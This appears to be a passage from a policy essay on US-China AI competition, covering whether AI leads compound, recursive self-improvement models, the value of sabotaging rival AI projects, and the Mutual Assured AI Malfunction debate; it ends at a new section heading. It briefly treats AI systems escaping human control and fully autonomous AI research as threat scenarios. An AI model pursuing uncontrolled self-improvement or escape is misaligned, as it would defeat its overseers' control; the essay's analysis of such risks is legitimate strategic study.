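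The premise that a lead in AI takes a long time to turn into usable force is weakest for software. A leader with enough chips can run many copies of a new model at once, and a lead of several months is long enough to use them for cyberattacks. The premise still holds for most of what armed forces do, because buying drones and other equipment, connecting new systems to old ones, and training people to use them usually takes years.

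Huntington's reasons for calm therefore apply better to AI used in tanks and aircraft than to AI used in cyberattacks. A leader that wanted to exploit a short lead would probably have to use software, so what it could achieve would depend on how much damage software alone can do.

### What public scores leave out

All these measurements start when a developer releases a model, but the developer may have had it for months. Edwards and Emberson point out that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best public one, and the best unreleased Chinese model is one month ahead, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of nine. Chinese developers may keep models back as well, so the public lag could be either shorter or longer than the real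 one.

Scores also don't measure what a government can use. An intelligence agency might get a model before its public release, or a company might refuse to let the agency use its model for attacks. Security rules could keep the newest systems off military networks for a year, longer than the lag between the two countries. The United States could then have the better public model while China's forces used the more advanced AI.

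Finally, a score describes one copy of a model. When China matches an American model, the United States could still run roughly seven to sixteen times as many copies, by the estimates of computing power given earlier. This assumes that both countries used the same share of their chips and that each copy needed the same computing power. The advantage would matter for cyberattack, where many copies can search for weaknesses at once. It could matter even more for AI research, because copies that help build the next model might lengthen China's next lag.

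## When a lead in AI would grow instead of shrinking

China has stayed roughly seven months behind the United States in AI for more than three years. The American lead would compound if being ahead helped the United States advance faster than China. That depends on how much a lead contributes to further progress and how quickly China acquires what the United States has learned.

### How a lead could feed itself

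The most discussed way for a lead to grow is recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe it as a loop. Researchers find more efficient algorithms, which let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing power. The developer can then train a more capable model, which helps to find the next improvements. If state A has better models than state B, A's researchers get more help from them, so the gap may widen even if both states have equally good researchers.

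A lead can also grow because the leader learns from its users. When many firms use A's systems, they reveal failures and produce data for training the next system, which then attracts more users. This can happen even if AI does no research.

A leader in AI can spend its earnings on more chips and data centres. Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, but they add that investors still finance most of these companies' spending. A lead may therefore grow because investors expect the leader to do well, and it could quickly stop growing if they lost confidence.

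Diffusion through published research, staff moves and distillation works against all three routes. Governments can slow diffusion, but *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls may only delay it. Diffusion also doesn't close every gap. On a leaderboard based on human votes, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 percent in August 2024, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the lead at 3.3 percent in March 2026.

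The leader's progress can also stall, because new algorithms may need larger training runs and more experiments than its chips, electricity or money allow. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But these limits do not necessarily help the laggard. If research depends on large experiments, the state with several times as many chips can run more of them, and a shortage that slows both states may still widen the lead.

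### A simple equation for the gap

The simplest way to combine these forces is to suppose that the gap G changes at a rate proportional to its size:

dG/dt = (f − d)G

Here f is the strength of feedback and d is the speed of diffusion, both per year. The equation is only an illustration, and the values are hypothetical. If f is 0.5 and d is 1.5, the gap halves in about 8 months. If f is 2.5 and d is still 1.5, the gap doubles in about 8 months.

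The gap grows whenever f is larger than d, so a small change in f can turn a transient lead into a compounding one. With d at 1.5, raising f from 1.4 to 1.6 would switch the gap from halving every seven years to doubling every seven years. Both rates are slow, so the change would be hard to notice at first.

The American lead has persisted without clearly compounding, which suggests that something else keeps it open, such as a larger supply of chips. Suppose this adds a fixed amount s to the gap each year. As long as f is below d, the gap settles at

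G = s / (d − f).

If s is 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index and d − f is 1, the gap settles at 8 points, about its current size. If f then rises by 0.5, the gap grows to 16 points and stops there, so a widening gap does not prove that a lead has begun to compound. A steady gap also doesn't show how fast diffusion is, because the gap would still settle at 8 points if s were 0.8 points a year and d − f were 0.1.

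### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma (2026) builds a fuller model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report from February. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead until no policy available to the laggard can restore the balance in time to matter. The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and the hardware they have to run it. These gaps determine the income gap, which affects how much each bloc invests in hardware. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

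Even if each gap would close by itself, they can grow together. Suppose the technology gap would close at rate a and the gap in use at rate b. Let p be how strongly wider use improves a bloc's technology, and q how strongly better technology increases use. When hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds if

pq > ab.

For example, suppose a and b are both 0.2 per year, so ab is 0.04. If p and q are both 0.1, pq is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, pq is 0.09 and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. In the model, an intelligence explosion occurs when AI speeds up its own progress so much that a falls below zero and the technology gap widens even without wider use.

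When hardware is scarce, it limits how much AI each bloc can use, which might seem to hold the leader back. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, run more AI, learn from it and earn still more. With h as the rate at which the hardware gap would close and r as the strength of the link from income to hardware, the lead compounds if

pr > a(h − r).

If a and h are both 0.2, r must exceed about 0.033 even with the strongest learning effect Sytsma considers (p = 1). On his scale, that means investing a little over 3 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure each year. He put global spending on cloud infrastructure at around 0.4 percent of world output in late 2025, so this route might require something closer to wartime mobilisation.

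Sytsma also varies how quickly investment follows productivity. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't stop a lead from compounding if better technology and wider use already reinforce each other.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years.

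The lead faded and the two blocs converged in about a fifth of the simulations, while in the rest the lead compounded, though often slowly. About half of all the simulations reached Sytsma's threshold for an extreme outcome, a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. To reach it from equality, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percent a year while its rival's stagnated. Where the lead compounded without reaching the threshold, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

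A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads compounded. With fast investment, the share of cases reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one, while the share converging stayed near 20 percent. In this model, a lead of a few months can become permanent if the feedback is strong, and even a two-year lead can disappear if the feedback is weak.

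These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for the technology gap, from closing at 30 percent a year to widening at 50 percent a year, so they are not probabilities. With that range, the gap widened by itself in about five out of every eight simulations, which in the model always makes the lead compound. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 others, only 82, or about one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap, 80 of them because of reinvestment in hardware.

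Much depends on the upper limit of 50 percent a year. Sytsma bases it on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, who think that automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times faster. He takes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of software progress as relevant, and assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra progress remains after diffusion. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 20 percent. Sytsma's equation also makes a stronger assumption than Eth and Davidson's estimate. They describe progress that is faster by some multiple, while in his equation the leader's speed advantage keeps growing as the gap widens.

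The other parameters also stay constant, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would stop growing at a very large but finite gap. He leaves out alliances, other countries and AI systems that escape human control.

### Why a laggard would want to act early

Sytsma then tested two packages of measures that a laggard could take once the leader's income reached five times its own. One restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its investment in hardware. The other uses standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to limit where the leader can sell its AI. The table shows the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each package prevented.

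| Laggard's measures | Self-improving AI | Use and investment only |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and hardware, weakly | 3 | 30 |
| Restrict chips and hardware, strongly | 12 | 93 |
| Restrict markets, weakly | 0.3 | 10 |
| Restrict markets, strongly | 0.8 | 19 |

A laggard gained most by acting while the gap was small. Against self-improving AI, strong chip restrictions prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the laggard imposed them early, and this share fell quickly as it waited. In an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that a policy that works when the leader is twice as rich may fail when the leader is five or ten times as rich.

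He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but his results only partly support this. When AI was not self-improving, strong restrictions worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. At a fivefold gap, strong restrictions prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak restrictions did.

Sytsma discusses economic measures, not war. But if a laggard does best by acting while the gap is small, it has the same reason to hurry as a state considering preventive war. The leader's window of vulnerability comes early, when its progress is easiest to hold back. If the laggard does nothing, it can expect to be vulnerable itself later.

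A laggard may also lack peaceful means of slowing the leader. If it doesn't supply the leader's chips, it can't withhold them, but it could destroy the leader's hardware by sabotage or bombing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both states choose sabotage even though cooperation would give them the highest economic growth.

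How long a laggard has to respond depends on whether AI can improve itself. In Sytsma's simulations, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI, although some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it. Even the slower growth could lead to preventive war, since Krainin found that a gradual shift in power can cause one if it persists. But the laggard would have more time to try other measures first.

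To respond in time, a laggard would also need to recognise that the lead was compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number for AI research that works like the reproduction number of a disease. If it is above one, the effects of each improvement grow over later rounds of development, and if it is below one, they fade. A developer can cross this threshold before its progress visibly speeds up, and can also progress rapidly without crossing it. A laggard might therefore have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until action would have little effect.

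### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress enough

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without any growth in researchers or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. The acceleration would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent for each point.

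The real figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high, but even if it were true, productivity would have risen about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about eleven times as productive.

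The threshold is uncertain. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the current return of 9 percent. That 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the return has probably risen over that time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote the paper said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

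Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. The second result is probably more important, because choosing what to try next is a part of research that people might otherwise have to keep doing.

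Writing more code does not speed up research proportionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more. Algorithms can have similar bottlenecks. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45 percent, but further work on that process can save at most another 5 percent of the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause growth spurts of this kind. A lead from such a spurt would widen for a while and then stop growing, giving the laggard a chance to catch up.

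Some sceptics expect such friction everywhere. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because waste and repetition increase as developers add more AI agents and computing power. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett points to shortages of data and computing power. But bottlenecks do not rule out a large speed-up while people are still involved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in a risk report. It also doubts that staff surveys reliably measure AI's contribution.

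Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Clark's forecast could come true without self-sustaining acceleration, because fully automated research can still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

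Self-sustaining acceleration does not necessarily produce a compounding lead, because the laggard's progress may accelerate too. Suppose B stays seven months behind A, but the length of task that AI can complete doubles every month instead of every four. A's AI could then complete tasks 128 times as long as B's, up from about 3.4 times. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill between developers could lead to very different capabilities. So A could briefly have an enormous advantage, even though B would reach A's present level seven months later. A's motive to act before its lead expired would then be much stronger than it is today.

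### From economic to military dominance

If the leader's income were a hundred times the laggard's, 1 percent of it spent on armed forces would equal the laggard's entire economic output. A leader that kept such an advantage for long could presumably build far stronger forces. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describes a February 2026 paper by a team at OpenAI that similarly argues that AI's largest effect on security will come from changing the foundations of national power, not from autonomous weapons or cyber operations. But Sytsma models income, not military power, and says a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader could force others to obey.

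A lead in research is even further from military dominance. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) find that the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI's potential. AI progress might also accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A state could then pull far ahead in software, and perhaps in cyberattack, while AI improved much more slowly at supplying an army or judging an enemy's intentions.

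The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage is more demanding. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". In Sytsma's terms, a state with a decisive economic advantage keeps pulling ahead of its rival in income, while a state with a decisive strategic advantage could also prevent any rival from challenging it. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to turn its wealth or research into usable force and overcome whatever its rivals could still do to it.

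Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power extremely quickly and could also undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the increase were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and stay roughly level. They could also attack or threaten the leading project before it finished.

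Sytsma cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that decisive advantages could emerge even if technology improved continuously, and Davidson, who argued in 2025 that faster economic growth could make one state dominant through size alone. In Sytsma's own model, a compounding lead can grow for a decade without any sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman's claim that gradual progress would keep rivals level therefore holds only if diffusion is faster than feedback. Their point about interference applies either way, because a leader that needs ten years to become dominant gives its rivals ten years to respond, and a nuclear-armed rival might still be able to retaliate after that.

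## What an attack on a rival's AI project could achieve

An attack on an AI project can destroy buildings and machines, but a state with money and skilled staff can usually replace them, so the attacker mostly gains time. The value of that time depends on what would have happened to the lead without the attack.

### How much a delay changes the lead

Suppose A is L months ahead of B, and B's attack costs A D months of work. B keeps working in the meantime, so when A resumes, its lead has fallen to

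L − D.

If L is 7 months, which is about China's current lag, and D is 3 months, A's lead falls to four months. B would have to delay A by more than seven months to take first place. A also keeps the models it trained before the attack, and B still needs seven months to match them. If B fears a model that A already has, delaying A's next one doesn't protect B.

Retaliation can cancel the gain. If A strikes back and delays B by three months, the lead returns to seven months and both projects are three months late. An attack on something both states need, such as a foreign chip factory, could have the same result. The lead changes only by the difference between A's delay and B's. If both states choose sabotage, as in the simplest version of Root's game, and are equally good at it, neither gains on the other.

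A third competitor also reduces the gain. Suppose C is two months behind A and five months ahead of B. If B's attack delays A by three months, C takes first place, a month ahead of A. B is now five months behind the leader instead of seven, so it has gained only two months from a three-month delay. More damage to A would not help, because B would still be five months behind C even if A's project disappeared. In general, B's distance from first place falls by D or by the gap between A and C, whichever is smaller.

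If C is another company in A's own country, the country's lead falls by only two months. The United States is in roughly this position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close competitors, so China would have to delay all three to reduce the American lead by much. If C belongs to a third state, B has risked retaliation mainly for C's benefit. The United States would have a similar problem if it attacked one Chinese developer to lengthen its own lead, because China has dozens of others.

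### Transient and compounding leads

Suppose A is seven steps ahead and advances one step a month, while B advances one and a half. If B waits, it draws level in 14 months. If it attacks and stops A's work for three months, it draws level in eight. The attack brings parity six months sooner, but B would have reached it anyway, and even a perfect attack could bring it forward by only 14 months.

The value of the attack therefore cannot exceed what B would lose by waiting for the lead to end. In the earlier bargaining example, B lost 0.3 of a year's prize during a one-year lead, so an attack that cancelled the whole lead would be worth at most 0.3. B would lose the equivalent of 2 in a war. Sabotage that takes few resources might still be worthwhile. The limit no longer holds if B expects A to do something irreversible at its peak, such as start a war.

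If a larger supply of chips keeps the American lead over China steady, an attack that leaves most of the chips intact would narrow it only temporarily. With the earlier illustrative values for a steady gap, an attack that cut the gap from eight points to five on Epoch AI's index would lose half its effect in about eight months. B would have to attack repeatedly to keep the gap small.

The same three-month stoppage delays A for longer if A's lead compounds. Suppose A's lead, measured in months of B's work, is now seven and doubles every eight months, and that A becomes unbeatable when it reaches 28. Without an attack, A gets there in 16 months. If B stops A's work for three months, the lead falls to four and then takes about 22 and a half months to grow to 28. Including the stoppage, A gets there in about 25 and a half months, so the attack delays A by about nine and a half months, more than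 three times the length of the stoppage.

A late attack gains B less time. If B waits until A's lead is 20 months, the same three-month stoppage delays the threshold by only about five months. An attack after A has become unbeatable gains nothing. B therefore has a reason to attack early, even on weak evidence that the lead is compounding. If nothing else changes after the attack, A's lead starts to grow again and reaches the threshold later, so B has to use the extra time, for example to find more chips or reach an agreement with A.

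### What limits the delay

A state that loses a data centre, or the power supply to one, can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere, so the delay, D, is the shorter of the two times. If rebuilding takes eighteen months and moving takes two, D is two months. The state could also divert computing power from paying customers to training, so it might lose a lot of revenue before it lost much time.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect this problem to get worse for attackers, because developers are becoming less dependent on any one location and a determined government could put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that leading projects currently need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that protecting a project would take time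 and effort its owner could otherwise spend on getting ahead. These claims are compatible if AI projects are easy to damage now and become harder to damage as governments start to worry about attacks.

Chips take longer to replace than buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But A would keep the chips it already had, so losing new supply would slow its later growth more than its current project. Attacks on staff would delay the project only to the extent that others couldn't take over their work, and several competing American companies employ people with similar knowledge.

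Models are the hardest target to destroy because they are files, and their owner can keep copies in several places. But B can also steal files, which gives it an alternative to attack. Stealing A's latest model would immediately cut B's lag in model quality from seven months to almost nothing, whereas delaying A's work by three months would leave B four months behind. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model under current security. In a reply beneath their article, a reader who defends sabotage as a deterrent counts theft as a kind of attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft doesn't close the gap completely, since B may have fewer chips to run the model on and A is already working on the next one.

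### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence of how long an attack can delay a rival's project. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The table lists some of them, along with the 2025 strikes on Iran.

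| Target and year | Attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro plant, Norway, 1943 | Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs | Heavy-water production fell behind by a few months |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iranian aircraft hit it on the way home from another raid | Minor damage |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed it | Disputed |
| Several Iraqi sites, 1991 | US aircraft bombed them during the Gulf War | Heavy damage to some, none to others |
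| Zaafaraniyah plant, Iraq, 1993 | US ships fired cruise missiles | Significant setback to one method of enrichment |
| al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft bombed it before it started operating | Heavy damage, after which Syria bulldozed the site |
| Several Iranian sites, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed them | Estimates from a few months to two years |

Most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) identifies only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007. Both targets had concentrated their programmes in one place. By contrast, Fuhrmann lists six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set Iran's programme back significantly. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each site, it would have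 only about a 53 percent chance of destroying all six.

Attackers also have to know where the sites are. In 1991 the United States missed some Iraqi facilities because it did not know they existed or where they were. The largest data centres are harder to hide than a small enrichment plant, but a government that found one might not know which project was running inside.

The effect of the 1981 raid is disputed because Iraq changed its programme in response. France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count this among the indirect benefits of the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found instead that the raid sped up Iraq's effort to build a bomb. In her account, Iraq's work on a weapon had been half-hearted until then, and afterwards Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret programme.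 Similarly, after an attack on an AI project, a government that had left AI to private companies might take over the work, spend more on it and hide it. The attack could then speed up later models even if it delayed the next one.

The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program show how hard it is to measure the delay an attack causes, even afterward. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, and in early July the Pentagon put it at one to two years. If the United States led China in AI by seven months, a delay to the American project within that range could leave anything from a shorter American lead to a long Chinese one.

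An attack on an AI project could matter even if the delay it caused was not unusual by historical standards. Germany lost a few months at Norsk Hydro, which was a small part of a programme that lasted years, whereas three months would be almost half of the American lead in AI. But the attacks on nuclear programmes that worked best hit programmes that depended on a single site, and neither the American nor the Chinese AI industry depends on one.

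The record is less clear on whether fear of the consequences stops attacks. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks, and more evidence that states attacked when they expected the target to use its bomb or behave aggressively. But fear of the consequences did contribute to restraint in some cases. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one plan, but her government called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. The United States held back from bombing China's facilities in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, in part because it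 thought the military consequences would be too severe.

Neither kind of evidence applies easily to the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes several states that considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed country, including the Soviet Union during its border crisis with China in 1969. The only such attack he describes came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona complex and they landed nowhere near it. States may accept serious losses to stop a dangerous programme, but almost none are known to have attacked one when they risked nuclear retaliation.

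### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of an attack might deter a rival from starting a dangerous AI project, which would make the attack itself unnecessary. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could threaten every other state's survival if it alone controlled superintelligence, or if it lost control of it. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it got that far. Because each state knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name that recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that it could not survive the other's retaliation.

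Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disrupt a rival's AI project because it found the project threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because the threat is to stop the project, MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Under the proposal, a state would begin with covert operations to degrade the training of a rival's model, and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres if the rival continued. The state would reserve its most severe threats for what Hendrycks and his colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Governments would discuss in advance which activities they found intolerable, and would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals saw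 the protection as a step towards dominance. Over time, inspections and other verification would replace some of the spying and sabotage.

The claim that rivals would attack to prevent dominance depends on the belief that a lead can become insurmountable. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would gain such a lead, since China has been only about six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of months into dominance by letting the leader do research at machine speed. They quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His remark shows only that a leading developer takes the possibility seriously.

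James Fearon doubts the military half of the claim. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AGI is unlikely to give a state confidence that it could destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. The attacker could not rehearse the operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or deliver them by other means. If he is right, a laggard with a secure nuclear force could survive even a compounding lead, and would have less reason to risk a war to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that superintelligence "might" undermine nuclear deterrence, but even a small chance of that could be enough to persuade a government to attack.

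### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know roughly what the other is building. Wildeford and Delaney argue that an AI project may be hidden, and that even if it is visible, outsiders may be unable to judge how dangerous its models are. A nuclear attack, by comparison, is usually easy to see coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, raises the same difficulty. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their point that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war.

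Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would improve visibility. They add that most AI laboratories have lax security and that intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on them. Their first point is a large concession. If states cannot see each other's progress clearly, they may attack too early or too late under any doctrine, but this will do more harm to a doctrine that depends on timely attacks. MAIM also cannot safely rely on lax security, because a government that expected sabotage would presumably tighten it.

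Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, the launch of a weapon. AI progress has no equivalent, so the leader could advance in steps too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the trigger. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

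Even if there is enough time, recursive self-improvement may be hard for a rival to recognise from outside. AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code, while people still direct the work. Human involvement could shrink gradually, with no clear end point.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. In both examples, though, everyone can see when the forbidden act has happened. If the act is hard to observe,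 a vague threat gives the leader more room to continue and makes the laggard more likely to make a mistake.

### Whether sabotage would last, and what it might provoke

The RAND researchers doubt that a threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, because the state would be about as badly off giving up its project as losing it to an attack. Suppose, for example, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state, and that sabotage would waste 10 it had spent on the project. If its only alternative is to stop and get nothing, the state will stop only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 91 percent.

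Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop AI development to be useful. A state could tie its threats to especially risky methods, above all recursion, and leave slower ones alone. In the example, if A had a slower route that its rivals would tolerate and that was worth 30, it would choose that route if the chance of sabotage were above 64 percent. This is a good reply, but 64 percent is still a high threshold for attacks that no state has tried on this scale. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a destroyed data centre can be rebuilt and that work can move elsewhere. Mazarr's essay adds that any state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack.

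Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of attack is useful even when the rival ignores it. They argue that a rival that wants to continue has to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and that its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. But a peaceful government that feared attack would also disperse and protect its AI projects, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. A laggard that treated such measures as proof of hostile intent could convince itself to go to war.

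The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as a successful use of ambiguity. If it has protected the American power grid from cyberattack, it could protect American data centres too, which would make China's threat to attack them less believable.

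Mazarr argues more broadly that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may mistakenly see one.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence would tempt governments to attack in any case. Their ladder of small, early steps is meant to give governments options to try before missiles. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of MAIM as unilateral and coercive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. But A's response will depend on how its government sees the sabotage. If it regards its project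 as ordinary commerce rather than a bid for dominance, B's first small step may look like an unprovoked attack.

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a further 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. His estimates also imply about a 42 percent chance that attacks will cause such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down. These are rough personal judgements, and the last two are not fully independent because, as he notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

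### MAIM if leads are transient

If both states expected the gap to stay small, fear of dominance would give neither much reason to sabotage the other. The reader who defended MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article agrees, provided the states are highly confident that the gap will stay small throughout. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion about a China that chose to be a fast follower, but adds that a chip shortage might stop it from competing even if its models were equally good.

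The threat would also be hard to believe. If China gained only a few months from an attack on American data centres, and would have caught up with today's systems in seven months anyway, American leaders would doubt that China would risk a war. MAIM would then have little effect on ordinary AI development, but there would also be less to deter. The threat becomes more believable as a lead nears the point where it compounds, because a short delay then matters much more.

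But even a temporary lead can be dangerous. If recursive self-improvement sped up both states' progress, a seven-month lead could briefly give the leader an enormous advantage, and the laggard would have to judge whether the leader could do irreversible harm in that time. Short leads remove the motive for sabotage only if they are also too small or too hard to exploit before they end.

In MAIM, B also has a reason to stop A if it believes A is about to build a system that A cannot control, whether A is seven months ahead or level. Hendrycks and Khoja say a recursion would alarm even A's allies for this reason. Slowing A alone would not remove the danger, because C or B itself might build the same system a few months later. A state that attacked for this reason would have to restrain its own project too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to restrain its project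 if the United States also slowed down.

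## Whether a short lead can force concessions

A leader that decides not to attack its rival can still use its lead to make threats. A threat works only if the target's government chooses to give way, and a government that expects to be weak for only a few months may prefer to wait.

### What a leader needs

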